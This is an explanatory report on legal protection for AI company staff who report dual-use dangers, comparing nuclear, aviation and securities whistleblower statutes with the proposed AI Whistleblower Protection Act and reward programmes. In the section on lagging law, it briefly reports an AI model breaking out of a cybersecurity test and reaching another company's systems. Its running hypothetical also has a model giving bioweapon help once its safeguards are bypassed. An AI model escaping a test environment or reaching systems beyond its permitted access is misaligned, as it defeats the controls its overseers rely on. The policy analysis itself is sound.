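# Whistleblower protection for AI developers' staff who report dual-use dangers: what other industries' rules offer

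## What whistleblower law does and what AI staff would report

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. A report that the law protects is called a protected disclosure. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for making one. Such punishment is called retaliation, and it includes dismissal, a lost promotion or forfeited shares. The usual definition of a whistleblower is too narrow for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026), a reference list for the US Congress, describes whistleblowers as employees who report "misconduct or illegal activity" by their employers. Staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models may instead need to report a danger that arises from lawful work.

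The dangers at issue are dual-use capabilities, which are abilities of an AI model that serve legitimate work and could also help cause serious harm. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both those who repair it and those who want to break in. A model with extensive knowledge of biology helps a vaccine laboratory and might help someone planning an attack. Companies test for such abilities before they release a model, so the first person to learn of one is likely to work for the company.

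### A tester with something to report

This report uses one hypothetical case throughout. A safety tester at an AI company finds that, after a little effort to bypass its safeguards, a new model gives effective help with developing a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, which breaks no law. The tester wants to tell the government.

The case adapts an example from *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers by the legal research group LawAI. The guide uses the example to show a gap in California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The statute covers public and private employees, protects reports made to a government agency or inside the company, and bars company policies that prevent such reports. But the report must concern a violation of a law or regulation, and the tester can't point to one. *The California Report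 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Newsom appointed, adds that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. California has since enacted SB 53, in force since January 2026, which protects some AI staff who report catastrophic risk.

### The six parts of a whistleblower law

Any whistleblower law has to settle six things: whom it covers, what they may report, to whom, how sure they must be, who must prove what in court, and what the worker gets for winning. A gap in any one can leave the tester unprotected.

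Whistleblower laws often protect only employees, but AI developers also rely on contractors, unpaid advisers and outside firms that test their models. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the law to independent contractors, subcontractors, advisers and interns. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from a non-profit that supports AI insiders, would add former employees, job applicants, board members and outside testing firms. A statute that protects only the developer's own employees may do nothing for a tester at an outside firm when the developer ends the firm's contract.

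Laws differ most over what a person may report. Some, like California's general statute, protect only reports of illegality. Others also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. LawAI notes that Illinois does this for every employee in the state. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a similar standard for government staff. So before SB 53, the same report would have given the tester a decent claim in Chicago but a poor one in San Francisco.

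Safety testers face a further problem because raising concerns is a central part of their job. Lawyers call concerns that a worker raises as part of the job "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that where a statute doesn't address duty speech, an employer can argue that a tester who flagged a result was only doing her job and so never made a protected disclosure.

Then there is the question of whom she may tell. Wilson and colleagues distinguish three levels:

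- Internal disclosure is a report within the company, for instance to a manager or the board.
- External disclosure is a report to a public authority, such as a regulator.
- Public disclosure is a report to the press or to anyone else outside the company and the government.

People move between these levels as they lose patience. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that half of the whistleblowers it examined first reported internally and half externally, which includes going to the press, but at least 83% eventually reported externally. The true shift towards external reporting is probably smaller, because the sample includes famous cases such as Chelsea Manning and the source of the Panama Papers, and reports that a manager resolves quietly seldom become famous. Even so, a law that protected only reports to the government would leave many whistleblowers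 unprotected when they first told their boss.

Whistleblower laws commonly require a reasonable belief, which protects a mistaken report if a person with the same knowledge could have believed it. (The Illinois statute refers instead to a "good faith belief", which depends mainly on whether the particular worker was honest.) Under a reasonable-belief test, the tester need not prove that the model's help would work in practice, but she needs results that another competent tester would take seriously. It is harder to settle what her belief must be about, because she may be quite certain what the model did in her tests and have no idea whether anyone will ever misuse it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that experts disagree so much about AI risks that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove.

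An employer that retaliates rarely admits it. The company will say it dismissed the tester because of a reorganisation or her performance. Many US statutes deal with this by splitting the burden of proof, and Ganz and Koch recommend the same for AI. The worker must first show that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning that it played some part. She has to prove this only by a preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Suppose the company dismisses the tester two months after she speaks up, in a round of cuts that spares the rest of her team. The timing and the selection might well be enough to meet her burden. The company would then need strong evidence, such as poor reviews that predate her report.

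The usual remedy is money or the old job back, which the worker seeks through a lawsuit or a complaint to a government agency. At AI companies, the size of an award depends heavily on whether lost pay includes equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity, so an award that left out equity would miss about half the loss. They think courts would probably count it, but they want legislators to write it into the statute, because a worker deciding whether to speak cannot wait for a court to rule. Foreign staff who lose their job can also lose their visa.

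The tester can win her case and collect her back pay while the model stays on sale, because whistleblower law governs only how her employer treats her. Any action on the danger she reported depends on whatever other powers the government has.

Protection from retaliation also doesn't settle whether the tester may hand over company documents. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because the company keeps it secret, and people who disclose one can be sued or even prosecuted. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but LawAI explains that this applies only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester suspects no violation, so the immunity wouldn't cover her. However, Wilson and colleagues think a bare finding that a model poses a substantial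 risk may not be a trade secret, even if the methods used to train the model are.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Nobody outside the company can measure a model that it has not released or shared, whereas an inspector can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney. Even after release, only someone who knows what to ask and how to get past the safeguards can find a dangerous ability. Outside testing firms see some of this, generally because the developer gives them access, and governments see less. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap to several causes, including the speed at which the models improve, the difficulty of seeing how they work inside, the shortage of technical staff in government agencies and the mistrust between Washington and Silicon Valley.

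Advocates of whistleblower protection often support this argument with figures on fraud detection. Ganz and Koch write that such protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. The figures come from ACFE's *2016 report to the nations* (2016), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. The newest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), has similar results.

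| | 2016 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds first detected by a tip | 39.1% | 43% |
| By internal audit | 16.5% | 15% |
| By management review | 13.4% | 13% |
| Share of tips that came from employees | 51.5% | 55% |

The last row matters most here, because customers, suppliers and competitors send tips too. Staff reports exposed about a fifth of the frauds in the 2016 edition and just under a quarter in the 2026 edition, calculated by multiplying the share of frauds exposed by tips by the share of tips that employees sent. Anonymous tips made up 14% of all tips in both editions, and some may also have come from staff, so the true share could be a little higher. Staff reports still exposed more frauds than internal audit did, but by a much smaller margin than the usual quotation suggests.

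The figures also don't measure the effect of legal protection, although Ganz and Koch use them for that purpose. They count tips from customers, who have no job to lose, the same as tips from employees who fear retaliation. The closest evidence is on hotlines. In the 2016 edition, organisations with a hotline detected 47.3% of their frauds by tip, compared with 28.2% for organisations without one. But larger organisations are much more likely to have a hotline and differ from small ones in many other ways, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference.

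How ACFE collects its cases also limits what they can show. For the 2026 edition, it asked fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had each investigated since January 2024, and it kept only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The 43% is therefore a share of detected frauds only.

The number is hard to apply to AI, mainly because every case in the survey is a fraud against the employer. The company was the victim and had good reason to welcome the tip. The tester, by contrast, is alarmed by a decision her own company made. The typical fraud in the 2026 edition also ran for twelve months before anyone detected it, and a released model could do its damage much sooner. The survey supports the modest claim that people often notice what audits miss. It doesn't measure how many AI dangers staff would report, or how many more they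 would report if a statute protected them.

### One statute for each industry

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in American private companies. US employment law starts from freedom of contract, so, broadly, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. Congress has made exceptions piecemeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* traces them to the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which protected federal employees, and counts at least 18 industry-specific statutes that later extended protection to parts of the private sector. Scandals often prompted these exceptions, as when a series of them at corporations led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies.

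Railways, aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety all have their own whistleblower provisions. The number of such laws depends on what one counts. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* reviewed 40, 11 of them enacted after 1999. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, put the number at about 60 in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. Most of these sectors already had safety or conduct rules and an agency to enforce them, so Congress could add a whistleblower clause to the existing scheme, but it has created no such scheme for AI models.

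*A Public Calling for Private Employees*, a law review article, finds that the resulting protection is strongest for employees who help shareholders, for example by reporting securities fraud or embezzlement. Government staff are better placed than private employees. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, by the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the House of Representatives on whistleblowers, says that the Whistleblower Protection Act or a sector-specific law covers most career civil servants in the executive branch. If the tester had found the same result as a civil servant in a federal laboratory, she could probably have reported it as a danger to public safety without having to name a broken law.

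A tester at a private company needs another source of protection. Courts in about 45 states recognise a public-policy exception, which forbids an employer to dismiss someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Kohn told TechTarget that a valid concern about a catastrophic impact should qualify. But Wilson and colleagues write that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer violated. Kohn may turn out to be right in some states, but that is little help to a tester who needs to know whether she is protected before she speaks.

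Her other option is to present the danger as something that a statute does cover. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, told TechTarget that if a company lies to investors about the risks of its AI, an employee might be protected for reporting the lie but not for reporting the risk. OpenAI employees tried something like this in a July 2024 complaint. Wilson and colleagues say it treated the company's failure to keep its public safety commitments as a fraud on investors. They point out that under this reasoning, staff at the least careful developer would have the weakest claim, because a company that never made any promises cannot have broken them. Thirteen current and former AI company staff had complained in an open letter that year that ordinary protections miss risks that nobody yet regulates.

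There are four views on what AI should borrow from industries with longer experience of whistleblowing. The first is to copy the anti-retaliation law of nuclear power and aviation, as the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, would do. The second is to pay whistleblowers, as financial regulators do, and the third is to rely on no-blame reporting and channels inside the companies. The fourth, which draws on defence and intelligence, is to restrict who may be told, because a careless report about a weapons-related capability could spread the danger it describes. Many people hold more than one of these views. Ganz and Koch want tough anti-retaliation law and an anonymous channel in every company, but advise against extending US protection to public disclosures. LawAI also wants statutory protection, and suggests that industry would worry less about its trade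 secrets if a government channel were the only protected route.

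## The case for copying anti-retaliation law from nuclear power and aviation

Supporters of copying these laws see AI as another hazardous industry whose employees learn of dangers before anyone else, and they think Congress already knows how to protect such employees. It protected nuclear workers in 1978 and airline workers in 2000, and Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the AI WPA in the same line of statutes. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 whistleblower and AI groups later wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support it.

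Much of the argument is about cost. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), written for LawAI, points out that the bill wouldn't require a company to run a test, file a report or delay a launch, only to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report a problem. This understates the burden a little, because a company that dismisses a weak performer who has raised a safety concern would need good records to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. But complying would still be much cheaper than getting a licence or undergoing a compulsory audit.

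Bullock and Arnold also argue that the law lags behind technology. When the file-sharing service Napster opened in 1999, it wasn't clear whether its practices were legal. By the time the courts had ruled, new sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court didn't settle whether those were legal until 2005. An employee who is protected only if she reports illegal conduct would have to wait for the same process. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give a more recent example. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, they write, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her.

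Supporters also value the template because courts have spent decades interpreting it. When Congress reuses a phrase, judges usually give it the meaning it already has, so AI workers and companies would know roughly what their rights and duties were from the first day. How much they would benefit depends on which phrases Congress reuses.

### The three statutes

The oldest of the three is section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which covers people who work for nuclear plant operators and their contractors. It protects workers who report an alleged violation of nuclear safety law to their employer or the government, testify about one, or refuse to take part in one. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* that the statute didn't cover complaints made only inside the company, and Congress amended it in 1992 to cover them. Another appeals court, in *Mackowiak v.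 University Nuclear Systems* (1984), protected a quality-control inspector whose job was to find faults. That ruling is probably the best precedent for an AI safety tester whose employer argues that her warning was part of her job and therefore unprotected.

AIR21, the aviation statute of 2000, protects staff of airlines and their contractors. Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It covers only reports about violations of Federal Aviation Administration rules or other federal aviation safety laws. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly protects staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud or breaches of securities rules.

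All three statutes therefore require the worker to allege a violation of law, although she is still protected if she is reasonably mistaken about it. If Congress copied any of them and changed only the name of the industry, the tester whose company lawfully released a dangerous model would still have no claim.

Nuclear workers seldom have this problem because the rules on nuclear plants are so extensive. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require plant operators to find and promptly correct conditions that could affect safety, so an operator that ignores a known defect has usually broken a rule. AI developers have no comparable federal duty, so advocates of the template have to add to it. Bullock and Arnold borrow from two other laws. One lets federal employees report a substantial and specific danger, and the other lets railway workers report a "hazardous safety or security condition".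 Neither requires the worker to name a violation.

### From complaint to court

To use the template, a worker must complain to the Labor Department within 90 days of the retaliation under AIR21, or within what is now 180 days under the other two statutes. Missing the deadline can defeat an otherwise successful claim. In 1984 General Electric dismissed Vera English, a laboratory technician at one of its nuclear-fuel plants, after she complained about radioactive contamination that colleagues had failed to clean up. A Labor Department judge found in her favour, but the Secretary of Labor threw out the claim because she had missed the 30-day limit that then applied to nuclear cases.

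The complaint goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates retaliation under more than 20 federal statutes. An investigator first checks that the complaint describes a protected report, an employer who knew or suspected that the worker had made it, a punishment, and some reason to link the punishment to the report. At this stage, it can be enough that the punishment came soon after the report. The company then gives its side. Under AIR21, OSHA has 60 days to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred, though inquiries often take far longer.

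If OSHA finds reasonable cause, it can order the company to reinstate the worker immediately, and the company's objection doesn't suspend that order. Either side then has 30 days to ask for a full hearing before an administrative law judge. Appeals go to a review board within the Labor Department, then to a federal appeals court.

The OSHA investigator has to decide only whether the tester's belief was reasonable and whether her report contributed to her dismissal, not whether the AI model is dangerous. This partly answers the worry that a workplace safety agency knows little about AI, though judging whether a belief about biological weapons was reasonable also takes some expertise.

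All three statutes use the contributing-factor test and hold the employer to the clear-and-convincing standard. An employer can't meet that standard just by showing that it *could* have dismissed the worker anyway. In a 1997 nuclear case, *Stone & Webster v. Herman*, a federal appeals court remarked that Congress seemed to want to make it hard for nuclear companies to defend themselves.

If the Labor Department has issued no final decision on a retaliation complaint after a year, a nuclear worker can start afresh in federal district court. A worker at a publicly traded company can do so after 180 days. AIR21, the aviation statute, did not allow this when Congress passed it in 2000.

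Section 211 also protects a worker who refuses to take part in an unlawful practice, as long as she has told her employer what is unlawful about it. The railway statute also lets a worker refuse to work in a hazardous condition even if no law is being broken, but only if a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to remove the danger any other way. An AI engineer could use a similar right to refuse to switch off a safeguard, and a tester could use it to refuse to approve a release. But they would struggle to show that the danger is imminent, since a released model may do no harm for months.

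| | Section 211 (nuclear) | AIR21 (aviation) | Section 806 (finance) | AI WPA (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the report must concern | Violation of nuclear safety law | Violation of aviation safety law | Fraud or breach of securities rules | Violation of federal law, unanswered danger, or security lapse |
| Deadline for complaint to Labor Department | 180 days | 90 days | 180 days | 90 days, by reference to AIR21 |
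| Exit to federal court | After one year | None in the 2000 act | After 180 days | After 180 days |
| Express right to refuse | Yes, for unlawful practices | No | No | No |
| Back pay | Single | Single | Single, with interest | Double, with interest |

### Murray v. UBS and the question of intent

Courts disagreed for years on whether a worker had to prove that her employer meant to punish her, until the Supreme Court settled the question for section 806 in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024).

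Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He said two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to slant his reports. He told his supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review. Soon afterwards, the supervisor recommended removing him. UBS dismissed Murray in February 2012 and blamed its financial difficulties. After the Labor Department failed to decide his complaint within 180 days, he sued and won a jury verdict. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that it had to find retaliatory intent.

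The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the worker must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer acted out of hostility. In one of the Court's examples, an employer can break the law by moving a whistleblower because it believes he would be happier in a job without reporting duties. If the same rule covered AI developers, a manager who took the tester off safety work after she objected to a release could be liable even if he acted out of sincere concern for her stress.

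The ruling makes the template more useful to AI staff, because direct evidence of motive is rare and the company holds most of it. But in February 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial on a different ground, which left Murray without a final judgment thirteen years after his dismissal. The trial judge had told the jury that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court thought this let jurors find for Murray without deciding that his report did affect that decision.

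### What the AI bill copies

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) resembles the finance statutes much more than the nuclear one. Its list of forbidden punishments, its reporting channels and its option of going to court after 180 days closely follow section 806, though the bill adds blacklisting to the list. Its ban on waivers and forced arbitration is similar to one that Congress added to section 806 in 2010. Its double back pay and time limits for going to court match those in Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law. The Labor Department procedure comes from AIR21, which the bill adopts by reference. Little of the wording comes from section 211, and the bill omits the nuclear worker's right to refuse.

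*Murray* should apply at least to complaints before the Labor Department, because the bill uses the same verb as section 806, "discriminate", and the same burdens of proof. It is less certain to apply in court. Section 806 has a separate clause that applies the AIR21 burdens to court cases, while the bill applies them only to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor". A company could argue that in court the tester must meet the stricter test that often applies in employment cases, and show that she would have kept her job but for her report. A judge might well reject this argument, because every court case under the bill begins as a Labor Department complaint, but copying the separate clause from section 806 into the bill would remove the doubt.

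The deadline is a more serious problem. A whistleblower must complain to the Labor Department before suing under the bill. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, so AIR21's 90 days would appear to apply. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits. A tester who loses her job on 1 March would have until 30 May to complain. If she spent the spring looking for work and came to a lawyer in July, she could lose her claim as Vera English did, even though she would apparently have more than five years left to sue.

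### What the AI bill adds

The definition of an "AI violation" covers any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. Its most important new clause adds "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This clause does roughly what the duty to correct defects does for nuclear power, at least for the purpose of protecting reports. Our tester could use it, since she believes that the model is dangerous and that her company responded by releasing it.

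But the clause is narrower than the one for federal employees, who may report the danger itself. Under the AI WPA, the report must concern a *failure to respond* to the danger. If the tester emails her manager the afternoon she finds the problem, and the manager removes her from the project the next morning, the company could say that it had not yet failed to respond when she sent the email. Her best reply would be that it had already failed to install adequate safeguards. Congress could avoid this argument by also protecting reports of the danger itself.

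The bill also protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or near the state of the art. This clause mainly covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who had them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. None of the three older statutes has a similar clause. The worker need not show how much harm a theft would do, so an engineer who reports a badly secured server may have a simpler case than the tester.

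Luskin would also protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety protocols. She gives the example of staff who told the press that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4 Omni. Breaching a voluntary protocol may break no law, and it may be hard to show that a particular shortcut created a specific danger. A breach of a written rule is much easier to prove than a danger, but under her proposal a company could reduce its exposure by writing vaguer protocols.

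The bill also doesn't address duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs. It protects "providing information" to a supervisor and makes no exception for people whose job is to provide it, so a court could follow the nuclear inspector's case. Grassley evidently thinks federal employees need express protection for duty speech. In March 2026 he introduced legislation that would protect those "who are simply doing their jobs", as the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn put it in a press release carried by Capitol Releases.

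### Whom the bill covers and what they can win

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, a wider group than the wording of section 806 covers. Its definition of an employer includes any business that pays someone for work, not just AI developers. A hospital employee who reports that a diagnostic system breaks federal law would therefore qualify, just as someone at OpenAI would.

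The definition still leaves out some people who test models. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for her work, which excludes unpaid advisers. The same wording may leave a tester at an outside firm without a claim against the developer, because the firm pays her. Her warning to the developer's head of safety might not count as an internal disclosure either, since the bill protects reports to people who work for her own employer.

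She may report outside the company to Congress, the Attorney General, or a regulatory or law enforcement agency. Unlike Section 806, the AI WPA doesn't limit these agencies to federal ones, so a report to a state attorney general should qualify. A report to the National Institute of Standards and Technology might not, because it sets technical standards and isn't a regulator. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill doesn't cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They regard this as a sensible way to protect trade secrets, though they accept it may be "for better or worse".

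A tester who wins gets her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and her legal costs. At the pay levels Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic engineers, an engineer who spent a year out of work would receive about $1.1 million if back pay includes equity, and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it doesn't.

The ban on waivers responds to what happened at OpenAI. In May 2024 it emerged that the company had pressed departing staff to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but Bullock and Arnold point out that no law stops another company from proposing them. Under the bill, no contract could take away a worker's right to report to the government or within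 the company, or force her into arbitration first. The bill would have helped Kokotajlo only in part, because he wanted to be free to warn the public. It creates no right to criticise a company publicly, so the ban on waivers would not cover a contract that forbids such criticism.

Trade secrets are a related problem. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and gives no immunity for handing over confidential material. The existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only people who report a suspected violation of law. The AI WPA would protect people who report that a company ignored a danger, but it would not make ignoring the danger illegal. The tester could therefore describe her results to an official with some confidence, but attaching the test transcripts would be riskier. An express immunity for confidential reports of danger would fix this and fit the bill's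 existing limits on who may receive such reports.

The disputed dismissals that Sayidali and colleagues describe show where the template would help most. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. If her concerns met the bill's definition of an AI violation, she could use the timing as part of her evidence that they contributed to her dismissal, and the company would have to support its account with clear and convincing evidence. An outsider can't tell which side is right, and the template would help mainly by making the company, which holds the records, prove what happened.

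### Progress in Congress

The AI WPA has support from both parties but has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, backed a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460.

In June 2026 Grassley and his co-sponsor Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried a faster route by proposing amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call its text nearly identical to that of the AI WPA. They write that the amendment improves on the AI WPA by covering contractors, but the AI WPA already covers independent contractors.

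The defence bill then stalled in the Senate. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, after Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. The House passed its own version eight days later. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed one. Members were still negotiating the final text at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Leaders of both parties in the House backed restrictions on chip exports, but the whistleblower amendment was still undecided.

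Grassley also tried to pass the AI WPA by itself. Legal 500 reports that in late September 2026 he sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending in November, so the attempt must have failed. Legal 500 doesn't identify an objector or give a reason.

Other AI bills met objections in the same weeks. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a proposal to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his complaint that an open-ended mandate could reach even the software doctors use to check prescriptions. A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican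 objection*. Paul's argument would have less force against the AI WPA, which also applies to AI throughout the economy but doesn't require anyone to build anything. In April 2026 the Senate took up without objection a whistleblower bill to protect federal contractors, as the Congressional Record on GovInfo shows.

The rival proposals in the House are much larger. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues say its whistleblower protections include, "to an extent", the main features of the Senate bill: a reasonable-belief test, protection for internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration. They still consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

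Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for the most capable models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) adds that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

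Duties of this kind would make the template fit AI much better, because the first half of the AI WPA's definition protects reports of federal violations, and few federal rules now apply to AI developers. If the FRONTIER Act became law, an employee who knew that her company had concealed a safety incident could report a breach of a specific rule, as a nuclear worker can. The act might also address Luskin's concern about broken safety protocols if it required companies to follow the plans they publish.

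The same package could remove protection that AI staff already have. The June draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office told Saxena that federal law would supersede the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53 might survive, because they govern how a company treats its staff rather than how it builds a model. If they didn't, and Congress passed weaker terms or none in their place, AI staff in California would have less protection than they do now.

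Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to set a federal minimum, overriding only state AI laws that are less stringent. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The AI WPA is less of a problem because it has no clause overriding state law. After Vera English lost her federal claim, the Supreme Court ruled in *English v. General Electric* (1990) that she could still sue under state law because the nuclear statute didn't displace it. Section 806 expressly preserves workers' other rights, and the AI WPA would be safer with the same clause.

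The AI WPA will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats hold majorities in both chambers after the November elections.

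## The case for paying whistleblowers

Anti-retaliation law limits what an employee can lose by reporting but does not reward her for it. Under the AI WPA, the tester would at best keep her job, or win double back pay if she lost it. Supporters of rewards want to pay her for the report itself, usually with a share of the money the government collects from the company as a result.

They also want an office with the expertise to handle such reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND, proposes a central office to receive and investigate tips about the AI industry. The AI WPA would let the tester take her results to the Attorney General or to Congress, but it wouldn't provide either with staff who could assess a biological test.

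US law rewards whistleblowers in two main ways. The False Claims Act lets them sue on the government's behalf, while financial regulators pay them a share of the penalties that result from their tips.

### Private suits under the False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union army. It penalises people who defraud the federal government, for instance by billing Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, for treatment no patient received. Under its *qui tam* provisions, a private person can sue the fraudster in the government's name and keep part of any money recovered.

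The whistleblower files her complaint under seal, which hides it from the public and the accused company, and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it while the department investigates. The department then decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, she can continue alone. A company found liable must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the department took over the case and 25 to 30% if it didn't.

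Suppose an AI company sells a model to a federal agency after falsely certifying that it passed biological safety tests, and a court puts the agency's loss at $10 million. The company would owe $30 million before penalties, and a tester who exposed the lie would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government had intervened in her lawsuit. But she would receive nothing if the company had only released the model to the public, because the company would not have cheated the government.

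Defendants have long argued that the Constitution doesn't allow private suits of this kind. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed in *Zafirov*, reasoning that these whistleblowers exercise the power of federal officers, and that the Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint such officers. Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* describes the ruling as the first of its kind and traces it to concerns that three Supreme Court justices had raised.

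On 1 September 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously threw out the ruling, holding that whistleblowers are not officers because they don't hold a continuing position. But Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the trial judge must now consider whether the suits take away power that the Constitution gives to the president. Two other appeals courts are considering similar challenges, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

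An AI law that allowed the same kind of private suit would face this dispute too. A programme in which a regulator brings the case should avoid it, because the whistleblower only supplies information.

### The SEC and CFTC programmes

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created two programmes that pay whistleblowers, with nearly the same rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, runs one, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices futures and other derivatives, runs the other.

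A whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the regulator asks her about the matter. Her information must be original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or analysis. She can file anonymously if she has a lawyer, according to Silver Law Group (2026), a firm that represents SEC whistleblowers. If her information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, she can apply for an award of 10 to 30% of the money collected. In one of the firm's cases, a tip about a manipulation scheme led to a settlement of over $75 million and an award of $19.95 million.

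The SEC pays whistleblowers only once it has collected money in the case. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved staff a lot of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

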